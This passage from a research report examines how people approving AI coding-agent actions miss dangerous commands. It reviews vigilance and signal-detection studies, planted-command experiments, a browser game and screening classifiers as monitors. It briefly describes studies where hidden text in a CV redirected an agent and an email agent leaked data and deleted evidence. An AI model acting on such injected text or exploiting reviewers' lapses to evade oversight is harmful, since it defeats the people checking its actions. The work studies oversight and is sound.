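The effect of feedback is hard to explain if monitoring simply wears people out. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested that effect with 595 students in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. For nine minutes, characters flashed about once a second, and the students pressed the space bar when they saw a zero instead of a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, all the students paused for ten seconds, and about half of them saw their accuracy score for those 90 characters during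 the pause.

d′ fell by 0.17 per block without the score and by 0.03 with it. Robison and colleagues take this as evidence against resource depletion, the theory that monitoring uses up a limited mental supply that only rest can restore. Since a score provides no rest, they think it is more likely that people gradually shift their attention to other things unless they have a reason not to. They also cite several earlier studies in which feedback made no difference.

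### Two explanations from 1963

Early researchers mostly counted missed signals. In 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became more conservative during a watch while their sensitivity stayed the same, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

Mackworth and Taylor's observers watched a continuously moving clock hand that occasionally paused for a moment, while Broadbent and Gregory used sounds and lights that called for a response about once a minute or less often. As Klein and Feltmate point out, hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's experiment, so it was an odd basis for explaining a decline.

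In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another test with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds. People reported whether each flash was brighter than usual and how sure they were, and d′ again did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity declines only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor saw a decline in both easy and hard tasks, with d′ ranging from 3 down to 1. Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

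Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett proposed that observers repeatedly decide whether to attend to the display. An observer who looks away or daydreams reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. The resulting rates look like a more conservative criterion combined with lower sensitivity, as they did for the reviewer who stopped reading half of the requests.

### When sensitivity seems to fall

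By the late 1970s, there were enough studies to look for a pattern, and Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, Parasuraman gave people two 45-minute listening tasks. In one, they listened for a tone within a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. In the other, they listened for a tone slightly louder than the other tones, so they had to remember the usual loudness.

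Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Sensitivity fell only for people who listened for the louder tone at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four versions of the experiment, which suggests that listeners adopted a more conservative criterion whatever the task.

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. It fell in slow tasks as well as fast ones. They also separated judgments about physical features, such as brightness, from judgments about symbols, such as digits.

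Reading a command requires a judgment about symbols. Prompts also arrive slowly, and the reviewer has to compare each command with a remembered idea of what is safe. The average effect for tasks with these features was 0.78, but it comes from only three conditions. The pooled studies therefore give little direct evidence about reviewers of agent commands, even if they measured sensitivity correctly.

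### The floor problem

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these measurements could not be interpreted because people make so few false alarms in modern vigilance tasks. Suppose an observer detects 80% of signals at first and 63% later. False alarms should fall if the criterion has become more conservative, but rise if sensitivity has dropped and the criterion has stayed the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves. The table shows how many false alarms to expect in a block with 75 harmless items, as in Robison and colleagues' study.

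| False-alarm rate at the start | Expected at the start | After a criterion shift | After a loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

If the false-alarm rate starts at 10%, the two explanations predict clearly different numbers of false alarms. If it starts at 0.1%, most observers would make none in a block under either explanation. About 70% would make none even after the loss of sensitivity.

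When an observer makes no false alarms, researchers usually replace the zero rate with a small number so that d′ can be calculated. Robison and colleagues, for example, used 1%. This substitution can make a criterion shift look like a loss of sensitivity. With 1% in both blocks, an observer whose hit rate falls from 80% to 63% appears to drop from a d′ of 3.17 to 2.67, even if only the criterion moved and the true d′ stayed the same.

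Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more common. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream included as many lures as targets. The lures were names of creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets than the other words were. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall and the criterion seemed to become more conservative. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall.

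Hancock and Szalma (2019), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, repeated part of the study with 130 people in a laboratory. They replicated the results with corrected measures and with measures that do not assume bell curves. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, had already objected that Thomson and colleagues misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their study. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of that research. They also note that Thomson and colleagues' title limits the claim to "modern" tasks, which tend to be short.

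The floor problem weakens the evidence that sensitivity falls, but it doesn't rule out a loss. Mackworth and Taylor observed a decline in d′ in tasks where most conditions produced many false alarms.

### Separating lapses from the other causes

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, so they aren't enough to tell whether a decline comes from a change in the criterion, a change in sensitivity, lapses of attention or guesses made during lapses. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, got more information by varying the signal's strength and plotting how often people reported a signal at each level. Such a plot is usually an S-shaped curve.

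Each cause changes a different part of the curve. A more conservative criterion shifts it sideways, so people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top, because an inattentive person can miss even an unmistakable signal, and guesses during lapses can raise the bottom. An equivalent test for approval prompts would include planted requests ranging from slightly suspicious to plainly destructive.

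McCarley and Yamani compared the performance of 99 young adults in the first and last parts of a visual task. By the last part, participants had a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. Later studies with the same method have confirmed the criterion shift and the lapses more consistently than the loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, a pace chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The data gave decisive evidence against such a loss. The paper also reanalysed data from an earlier study and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity in that study to a poorly specified model.

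The experiment most similar to reading an agent's commands is in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley adapted the number task that Healy and Kubovy had used to study the criterion, and asked people to imagine that they were watching a computer network for malicious activity. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds, and people pressed a key if the numbers as a whole seemed too high. One set in five came from the "malicious" distribution. The task lasted 12 minutes, and the analysis covered 180 people.

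Gyles and colleagues assumed that a person is either attentive or lapsing on each trial. In their model, the probability of reporting malicious activity is

(1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φπ

R is the average of the four numbers, κ is the cut-off, and τ is the amount of random error in the person's estimate of the average. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The lapse rate is φ, and π is the chance that a lapsing person reports malicious activity.

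Between the first and last four minutes of a twelve-minute task reading simple numbers, the lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and π fell from 70% to 56%. At those averages, the chance of missing even the most extreme set of numbers would roughly double, from 1.5% to 3.1%. But people's estimates also became more accurate with practice, their cut-off didn't change, and their hit rate hardly changed. A developer's hit rate therefore won't necessarily fall over an hour just because it did for people watching a clock.

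### How many signals people expect

The criterion may become more conservative because people's expectations gradually change. *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969) varied the share of signals in a 40-minute visual task. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and looked for one that was slightly larger. Separate groups saw a larger disk in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows.

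When signals were more common, people detected more of them and made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal probability changes the criterion rather than sensitivity (d′), with people more willing to report a signal when signals are common. (One sentence in Klein and Feltmate's review describes the opposite effect, which does not fit the rise in false reports.) The criterion also became slightly more conservative during the task, especially in the groups with fewer signals, while d′ did not change.

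In the late 1970s, Craig proposed that people begin by expecting too many signals, and so report more than there are. As they adjust, the number of reports falls towards the number of signals, a pattern known as probability matching. Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies.

Full matching at an approval prompt would sharply reduce the share of harmful requests that a reviewer catches. The reviewer from the first worked example denies 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that reviewer makes about 51 denials for every harmful request. Full matching would cut this to one denial per harmful request and, with no change in sensitivity, reduce the hit rate from 80% to about 25%. Real users deny far more than 1 request in 1,000, but some of their denials are based on preference, so their denial rate doesn't show whether their suspicion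 has faded in this way.

### Why approving is not like watching a radar

Mackworth's observers had a single task and usually had nothing to report, whereas an approver has to respond to every prompt, often while doing something else. At 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, one arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, compared with 40 items a minute in several of the experiments above.

Some of these differences should protect approvers. In 1971, Broadbent concluded that sensitivity tends to fall when events come quickly, while slow streams of brief signals mainly make the criterion more conservative. He found no decline in detections when signals stay visible. An approval prompt normally stays on the screen until the user answers it, so a user who stops paying attention for a minute can still read the request afterwards. If Broadbent's findings apply to prompts, approvers should show at most a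 shift in criterion.

Doing other tasks between prompts may also provide the kind of break that helped Mackworth's observers. In an early experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, people watched a clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. They missed more signals and responded more slowly to the light as time went on, but pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. A developer who switches tasks between prompts gets a break from reviewing but may still have to concentrate.

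The main disadvantage is that the user wants to dismiss the prompt. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is also using it to get something done. That user has to follow the agent's plan and remember its earlier steps while pursuing a separate goal. A signal that stays on the screen doesn't help if the user dismisses it before reading it.

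Having to answer every item doesn't by itself prevent the decline. In one experiment, people had to classify every image in a stream and still missed more targets over time. Their criterion became more conservative, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a similar stream but responded only to images that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the others. Their criterion also became more conservative, and their d′ fell. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that such tasks normally produce few false alarms, so some of that apparent loss of sensitivity could come from the floor problem.

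### Tasks where people must withhold a response

Approval prompts resemble another family of laboratory tasks, in which people respond to most items and hold back for a rare one. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people see digits one at a time and press a key for every digit except, say, a 3. In a related task, people watch photographs of cities and mountains fade into one another, and respond to the cities but not the mountains. Pressing the key for a 3 is like approving a harmful request. Psychologists usually call this mistake a commission error, but in this report it counts as a miss.

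As the share of items that call for a response rises, people respond faster and make more of these errors. A criterion shift would produce this pattern, because people become readier to make the usual response. Robertson and colleagues, who introduced this kind of task in 1997, instead thought that routine responding leads people to withdraw their attention without noticing. *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance* (2005) challenged that account.

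Either explanation would be a concern for approvers, but Skinner and Giesbrecht caution that performance on these tasks also depends partly on inhibitory control, the ability to stop a response that is already under way. A person may recognise the 3 and press the key anyway, as Fleck and Mitroff suspected of people who missed rare tools. The digits also arrive at a fixed pace, so people can't stop to think. An approver can take as long as necessary, and usually has to choose between two buttons rather than do nothing.

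### Habituation to warnings

In the late 1960s, Jane Mackworth used habituation, the weakening response to a repeated stimulus, to explain the vigilance decrement. Michael Posner connected this explanation with brain activity in the 1970s. He reproduced a graph in which signal detection and the brain's responses to repeated stimuli were both weaker when events came closer together. This evidence was loose because, as Klein and Feltmate explain, the detection data came from a visual task and the brain data from a separate experiment with sounds.

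Research on computer dialogs began to provide more direct evidence in the 2010s. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell reported a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a request for consent. Users were more likely to accept when the request looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that years of clicking through such agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. However, the experiment compared designs and did not follow individual users over time to observe habituation.

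In 2013, Akhawe and Felt published data on more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's, so they did not ignore every warning. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates. Habituation could explain the certificate figure, but so could a correct belief that most of those warnings were false alarms, as Herley had argued.

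Brain imaging can show a weaker response even when the user's click stays the same. In 2015, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing and continued to fall, but it fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Changing a warning's appearance does not make it more likely to be true, so the smaller drop suggests habituation rather than a reasoned judgment about risk.

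Vance and colleagues followed people for longer in a 2018 study. Attention to repeated warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, users became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions that apps requested. Of the warnings in the four studies, these are the most similar to agent approvals, because each asked for a decision about what a program could do. However, they appeared only when people installed apps, while a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts in a single job. Users may become habituated to agent prompts much faster, but we can't tell from these studies how much faster.

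### Telling four causes apart

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for users who no longer pay close attention to what they approve. The term does not identify the cause. Misses late in a session could come from a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity, lapses or habituation, and each should produce a different pattern.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the hit rate later falls to 60%. The table gives the false-alarm rate that each cause would produce alone, assuming that a reviewer approves everything during a lapse.

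| Cause | Hits | False alarms | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion shift | Fall to 60% | Fall to 1.3% | Denials become slower |
| Lost sensitivity | Fall to 60% | Rise to 14.5% | Denials of harmful requests become slower |
| Lapses | Fall to 60% | Fall to 3.75% | Times vary more, with some very long delays |
| Habituation | Fall to 60% | Fall, by an amount that depends on how much the user still reads | Approvals become steadily faster, then slow down when a prompt looks different |

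Klein and Feltmate expect people to respond more slowly to targets both when their criterion becomes more conservative and when their sensitivity falls, so response times can't separate those two causes, but the false-alarm rate can. For the developer with 1,000 prompts a week, needless denials would fall from about 50 a week to 13 if the criterion shifted and to 38 with lapses, but rise to 145 if sensitivity fell. False alarms are easier to count here than in a nine-minute laboratory task because so many requests are harmless, provided that researchers leave out denials based on preference.

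Lapses and habituation are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the user approves without taking in the request. Lapses should come and go, and affect unfamiliar prompts as much as familiar ones. Habituation should grow with the number of similar prompts, even over several days, and weaken when the prompts look different. It may also affect some harmful requests more than others. Posner speculated that a rapid stream of repeated events makes people worse at processing similar signals. If so, a harmful `git push` that follows fifty ordinary ones would be harder to notice than an equally harmful command the user has never seen.

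That developer sees only one harmful request a week, which is far too few to compare hit rates early and late in a session. To make that comparison, researchers would have to plant harmful requests at different points in a session. They would also have to make some obvious and others subtle, to tell a conservative criterion from approving requests without reading them.

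## Miss rates measured on agent approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one planted dangerous command at an approval prompt. They denied 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic's screening classifier, software that judges an agent's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment measures misses directly, but it doesn't show why the testers missed so many.

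### One planted command per session

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

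The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands. Allowing for sampling error, the true denial rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 16%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers denied. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
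| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers denied 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If every tester had also reviewed the commands it allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A developer who gets 1,000 approval prompts a week, one of them harmful, and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones would stop a harmful action about once every seven weeks.

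### What the testers' sensitivity might have been

We can't calculate d′ because Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers denied harmless commands. The table shows what d′ would be for the same 13.6% at different false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 65 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 | 8.2 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | 3.2 |
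| 7% | 0.38 | 1.29 | 1.6 |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |

If the testers denied 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which Claude Code's users deny all prompts, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. If they denied 0.1%, their d′ was about 2, and they missed most of the dangerous commands because they were extremely reluctant to deny anything. If they denied 13.6%, they were choosing at random.

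The 3% false-alarm rate comes from other people doing real work, and some of their denials reflect preference. The testers were working on a project that belonged to nobody, so they had less reason to object to a slow test or an unwanted edit. Their false-alarm rate may therefore have been lower than 3% and their d′ higher than 0.8. The experiment should have produced enough data to settle this, since even ten ordinary prompts per session would have given more than 10,000 decisions about harmless commands.

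These d′ values all assume that the testers read the command, which is doubtful. The commands were clearly dangerous, and players of scalex.dev's browser game caught 88% of obviously destructive ones. If testers who read the planted command recognised it as often as those players did, only about 15% of testers read it. In that case, the other 85% approved it unread, and a d′ of 0.8 does not describe any tester's ability to recognise a dangerous command.

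### Whether the testers had a reason to read

With one dangerous command among 50 prompts, and the reading cost of 42 cents a prompt used earlier, even a perfect reviewer should read only if approving a harmful command would cost more than about $21. Real developers often have more than that at stake. The testers would have lost only a disposable project if they had approved a command that wiped the disk, so approving without reading may have been sensible, unless they thought a poor evaluation would affect their pay.

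Most developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment, so the testers' miss rate may be higher than that of developers working on their own code.

Two other features of the experiment work in the opposite direction. The testers knew someone was watching them, which tends to make people more careful. The planted commands were also easier to recognise than many real harms, such as a push to the wrong server. Nobody can tell from the published figures which influence was strongest, so 13.6% isn't an upper or lower limit on what developers catch at work.

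### After 50 prompts

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session denied it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts denied it about 5% of the time. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't state whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw a late command may already have differed from the others. Random positions would not fully solve this problem, because only sessions with more than 50 prompts can contain a command after the fiftieth, and people who approve quickly probably get through more prompts.

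Suppose careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 2%, however long they have been working. The hit rate would then fall from 17% to 5% if careful testers made up 54% of the early group and 11% of the late group, even though no tester's performance had changed. Selection alone seems unlikely to produce such a large difference between the groups, but it could account for part of the fall.

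The rest could come from any of the four causes of late misses described earlier, and the false-alarm rate would again help to separate them. If testers denied 3% of harmless commands early on, denying 0.5% later would fit a criterion shift with no loss of sensitivity. Denying 0.9% later would fit testers who had stopped reading most prompts.

### A company testing its own product

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made its classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The experiment counted only hits, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on its own employees' traffic. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't check how well they represent the harm agents do.

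The comparison is also with typical users rather than careful ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of the classifier, but they used deliberately ambiguous tasks and did not compare the classifier with human reviewers.

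These design flaws do not make it likely that people are much better than the classifier at catching plainly dangerous commands, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for modest flaws to reverse. The gap is much weaker evidence about what an attentive developer could catch.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic's reported approval rate for Claude Code rose from 93% in March 2026 to 97% in August, so the share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agents may also have made fewer unwanted requests. Some users had also switched to the classifier and no longer saw most prompts.

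The spread of allow-rules should have raised the rejection rate. If a group of users rejects 70 of 1,000 prompts (7%) and then writes rules that remove 300 routine prompts it would always have approved, it now rejects 70 of 700 (10%). Something must have more than offset this effect, but the two figures don't show what.

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through reflexively, but whether the rate supports this depends on the base rate of harmful requests. A 3% denial rate can prove that users miss harmful requests only if more than 3% of requests are harmful. If 10% were harmful, users would have to be missing at least 70% of them, but nobody has suggested that the base rate is that high.

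For lower base rates, we can compare users with the ideal reviewer from the earlier examples (d′ = 2, L/K = 100).

| Base rate | Ideal approval rate | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 600 | 97.0% | 54% |
| 1 in 300 | 93.7% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 83% | 84% |

If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the ideal reviewer approves only 83%, so an approval rate of 97% would suggest that users read too little or are too reluctant to deny requests. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, users deny more than they should. At about 1 in 600, they approve as often as the ideal reviewer, though they could still be denying the wrong requests.

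The 3% rejection rate also depends on how many commands users read. If they would reject 39% of the commands they read, the share of plans Anthropic says they reject, they read only about 8% of commands. But plans give users more to disagree with than commands do. If they would reject 7% of the commands they read, the share of all commands they rejected in March, they read about 43%. If they would reject only 3%, they read every command.

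The planted commands are better evidence of reflexive clicking. An ideal reviewer who approves 97% of requests catches 54% of the harmful ones, but the testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, which should have been easier to recognise than most.

### A browser game with many threats

The browser game by scalex.dev shows how people answer prompts when they expect danger. The 409,000 decisions came from more than 40,000 runs, or about ten per run. The game warned players about the threats, which made up 34% of the commands they saw. Players lost points for approving threats and for blocking safe commands, and the game could freeze for a couple of seconds after a mistake.

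The average player missed about one threat in three, but the rate varied widely with the kind of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a misspelled name | 33.4% |
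| Reaching beyond the task | Printing the file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Three `npm run` commands, including the `npm run analyze` described earlier, were among the eight threats that players missed most often. The log above the prompt showed the commands' damaging contents, but players still missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran outside code.

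Players also blocked many safe commands, including 59% of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server and 43% of requests to stop whatever program was using a particular network port. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. 7% of players approved everything. Since scalex.dev doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate, d′ can't be calculated for the game either.

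Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. Unlike the testers, they had answered only a handful of prompts by then, so accumulated fatigue probably doesn't explain the later misses. Players may have rushed as the clock ran out, according to the article.

### Why the difference is not a clean prevalence effect

The testers, who rarely saw dangerous commands, missed 86% of them, while the players saw many and missed a third. This fits the low-prevalence effect, and a shift in criterion could produce it without any difference in ability. If the players blocked 20% of safe commands, their d′ would be 1.27 and their β 1.3. Testers with the same d′ would miss 86% of dangerous commands if they blocked 0.9% of safe ones, and their β would be about 9.

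The players' β would then be about a seventh of the testers'. A drop in the base rate from 34% to, say, 1 in 50 would by itself justify a 25-fold difference in β, so people who adjusted only partly to the base rate could have produced both results. But the two groups also differed in nearly everything else.

| | Anthropic's testers | Players of the browser game |
|---|---|---|
| How often danger appeared | Once per session | 34% of commands |
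| Expectation of danger | Nobody told them what the study measured | The game warned them |
| Main task | Coding | Judging commands |
| Dangerous commands | All clearly dangerous | 37 threats, some disguised |
| Time | No time limit reported | A running clock |
| Feedback | None reported | Points and pauses after mistakes |
| Who took part | People paid to take part | People who chose to play |

The warning alone could explain much of the difference. Someone who has just learned that an agent may be stealing passwords will read the next command closely even if only one in 50 is harmful. The testers had no such warning and had another job to do. Before the planted command appeared, they had also seen nothing in the study to suggest that a harmful one was coming, so the base rate they had experienced was zero.

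Feedback tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect in visual search, so differences in feedback further complicate the comparison. The players got feedback while threats were common, which would teach them to keep denying. The testers saw their work continue after each approval, which may have taught them to keep approving, but the experiment didn't vary this feedback.

The gap is harder to explain by ability when similar commands are compared. The testers' commands were all clearly dangerous, and players of the game missed 11.7% of commands in the closest category, about a seventh of the testers' miss rate. Some players may have known more about commands than the testers did, but it is still more likely that most testers didn't read the command than that they read it and thought it was safe.

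To measure the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and change only the share of harmful commands.

### An experiment that reports both kinds of error

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports how often people approved actions they should have denied, and how often they made the opposite error. This is the 113-person experiment mentioned earlier. In one of its three groups, 34 people who didn't work in software approved or denied each of 18 actions during an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the task the user had given the assistant.

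People blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. The resulting d′ of 1.81 and c of 0.66 show that they could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well but leaned towards approval. Their β of 3.3 would be ideal only if a needless denial were about twice as bad as letting the assistant overreach.

That is less strange than it sounds, because some of the overreach was trivial.

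| Action beyond the task | Denied |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 65% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% |
| Read private messages | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 68% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% |

A fully informed user might be happy for the assistant to call the airport, in which case approving the call isn't a miss in the sense used here. If that action is excluded, people blocked 68% of the overreach and their d′ was about 2.0.

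People missed about a third of the remaining actions, even though the prompts described each action in plain language. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Rarity can't explain the misses, because 39% of the actions people saw were overreach. Some misses may have been deliberate, since the actions didn't affect anyone's real money or messages.

### What developers say they approve

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about their own work. They asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

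Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 202 answers the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code did less often approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands.

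A habit of reading an agent's code may not carry over to approval prompts, because the prompts interrupt the work and may concern actions that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a password file. Code review happens after the work is finished and covers what the agent wrote.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show which came first, and developers who approve freely may have caused more of the incidents they know about.

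These reports describe habits and don't measure miss rates. A developer who approves every internet search without a close look may never approve a harmful one, and may be right not to spend time checking. People are also poor judges of how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which code reviewers' stated intentions didn't match what they did.

The sample is selective too. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates and those that failed attention checks or were completed too quickly. They recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and didn't try to represent developers in general.

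### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when attackers have made an agent act against them. Their 303 participants used agents for jobs such as choosing a candidate from several CVs or answering email. Each person did three tasks, and attackers had interfered with the agent in all of them. In one, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates.

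After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The share who noticed was 8.6% among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 20% among those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

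The 8.6% is not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6% hit rate. Participants did not have to approve or deny a particular action, and some of the harm happened without a prompt, as when the email agent sent out private information and deleted the evidence. Participants might also have seen something odd, ignored it and forgotten it before they were asked. There was no comparison group whose agents were working properly, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong.

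People can miss harm even when it isn't rare. Every task in the study contained an attack, so a low base rate can't have caused the misses. The participants were trying to finish a job, and many didn't suspect the agent helping them.

Li and colleagues also report that technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other users, 6.8% compared with 9.6% in the disclaimer group. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in the description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in the results, so even the main percentages should be read with some caution.

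### Checking an agent's finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two, it contained a silent fault that the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

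Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, or 39%. They reported high confidence in 79% of the solutions in which they left the fault. People who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes.

Few participants skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those 65 they only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. Their checks produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, and they failed to recognise it in five of them. An approver can fail in the same ways, by checking the wrong part of a command or by seeing the dangerous part without understanding it.

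These people examined finished code, usually for several minutes, whereas an approver decides about a single action in seconds. A wrong calculation in a program may also not be harmful in the sense used here. The result depends heavily on the fault, since the share of people who fixed it ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Experience with Python helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults they were given and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

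Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the same held for approving agent actions, one harmless request would be enough to undo the caution a failure had caused. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and across all the tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure as after one.

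## Screening requests before a person sees them

If people miss harmful requests partly because nearly all requests are harmless, software could remove most of the harmless ones first. A screening classifier checks every request, lets most go ahead and flags the rest. The flagged requests may then go to a person for a decision or be blocked automatically. These two arrangements can perform very differently, even with the same classifier.

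### What the first stage changes

Let H1 be the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and F1 the share of harmless ones. The base rate among flagged requests, which is also the classifier's positive predictive value, is

pH1 / [pH1 + (1 − p)F1]

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, H1 is 0.89, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and F1 is 0.004. The base rate among flagged requests is then 0.00089/0.00489, or about 18%. The developer with 1,000 prompts a week would see about five flagged requests a week, and on average nearly one of them would be harmful.

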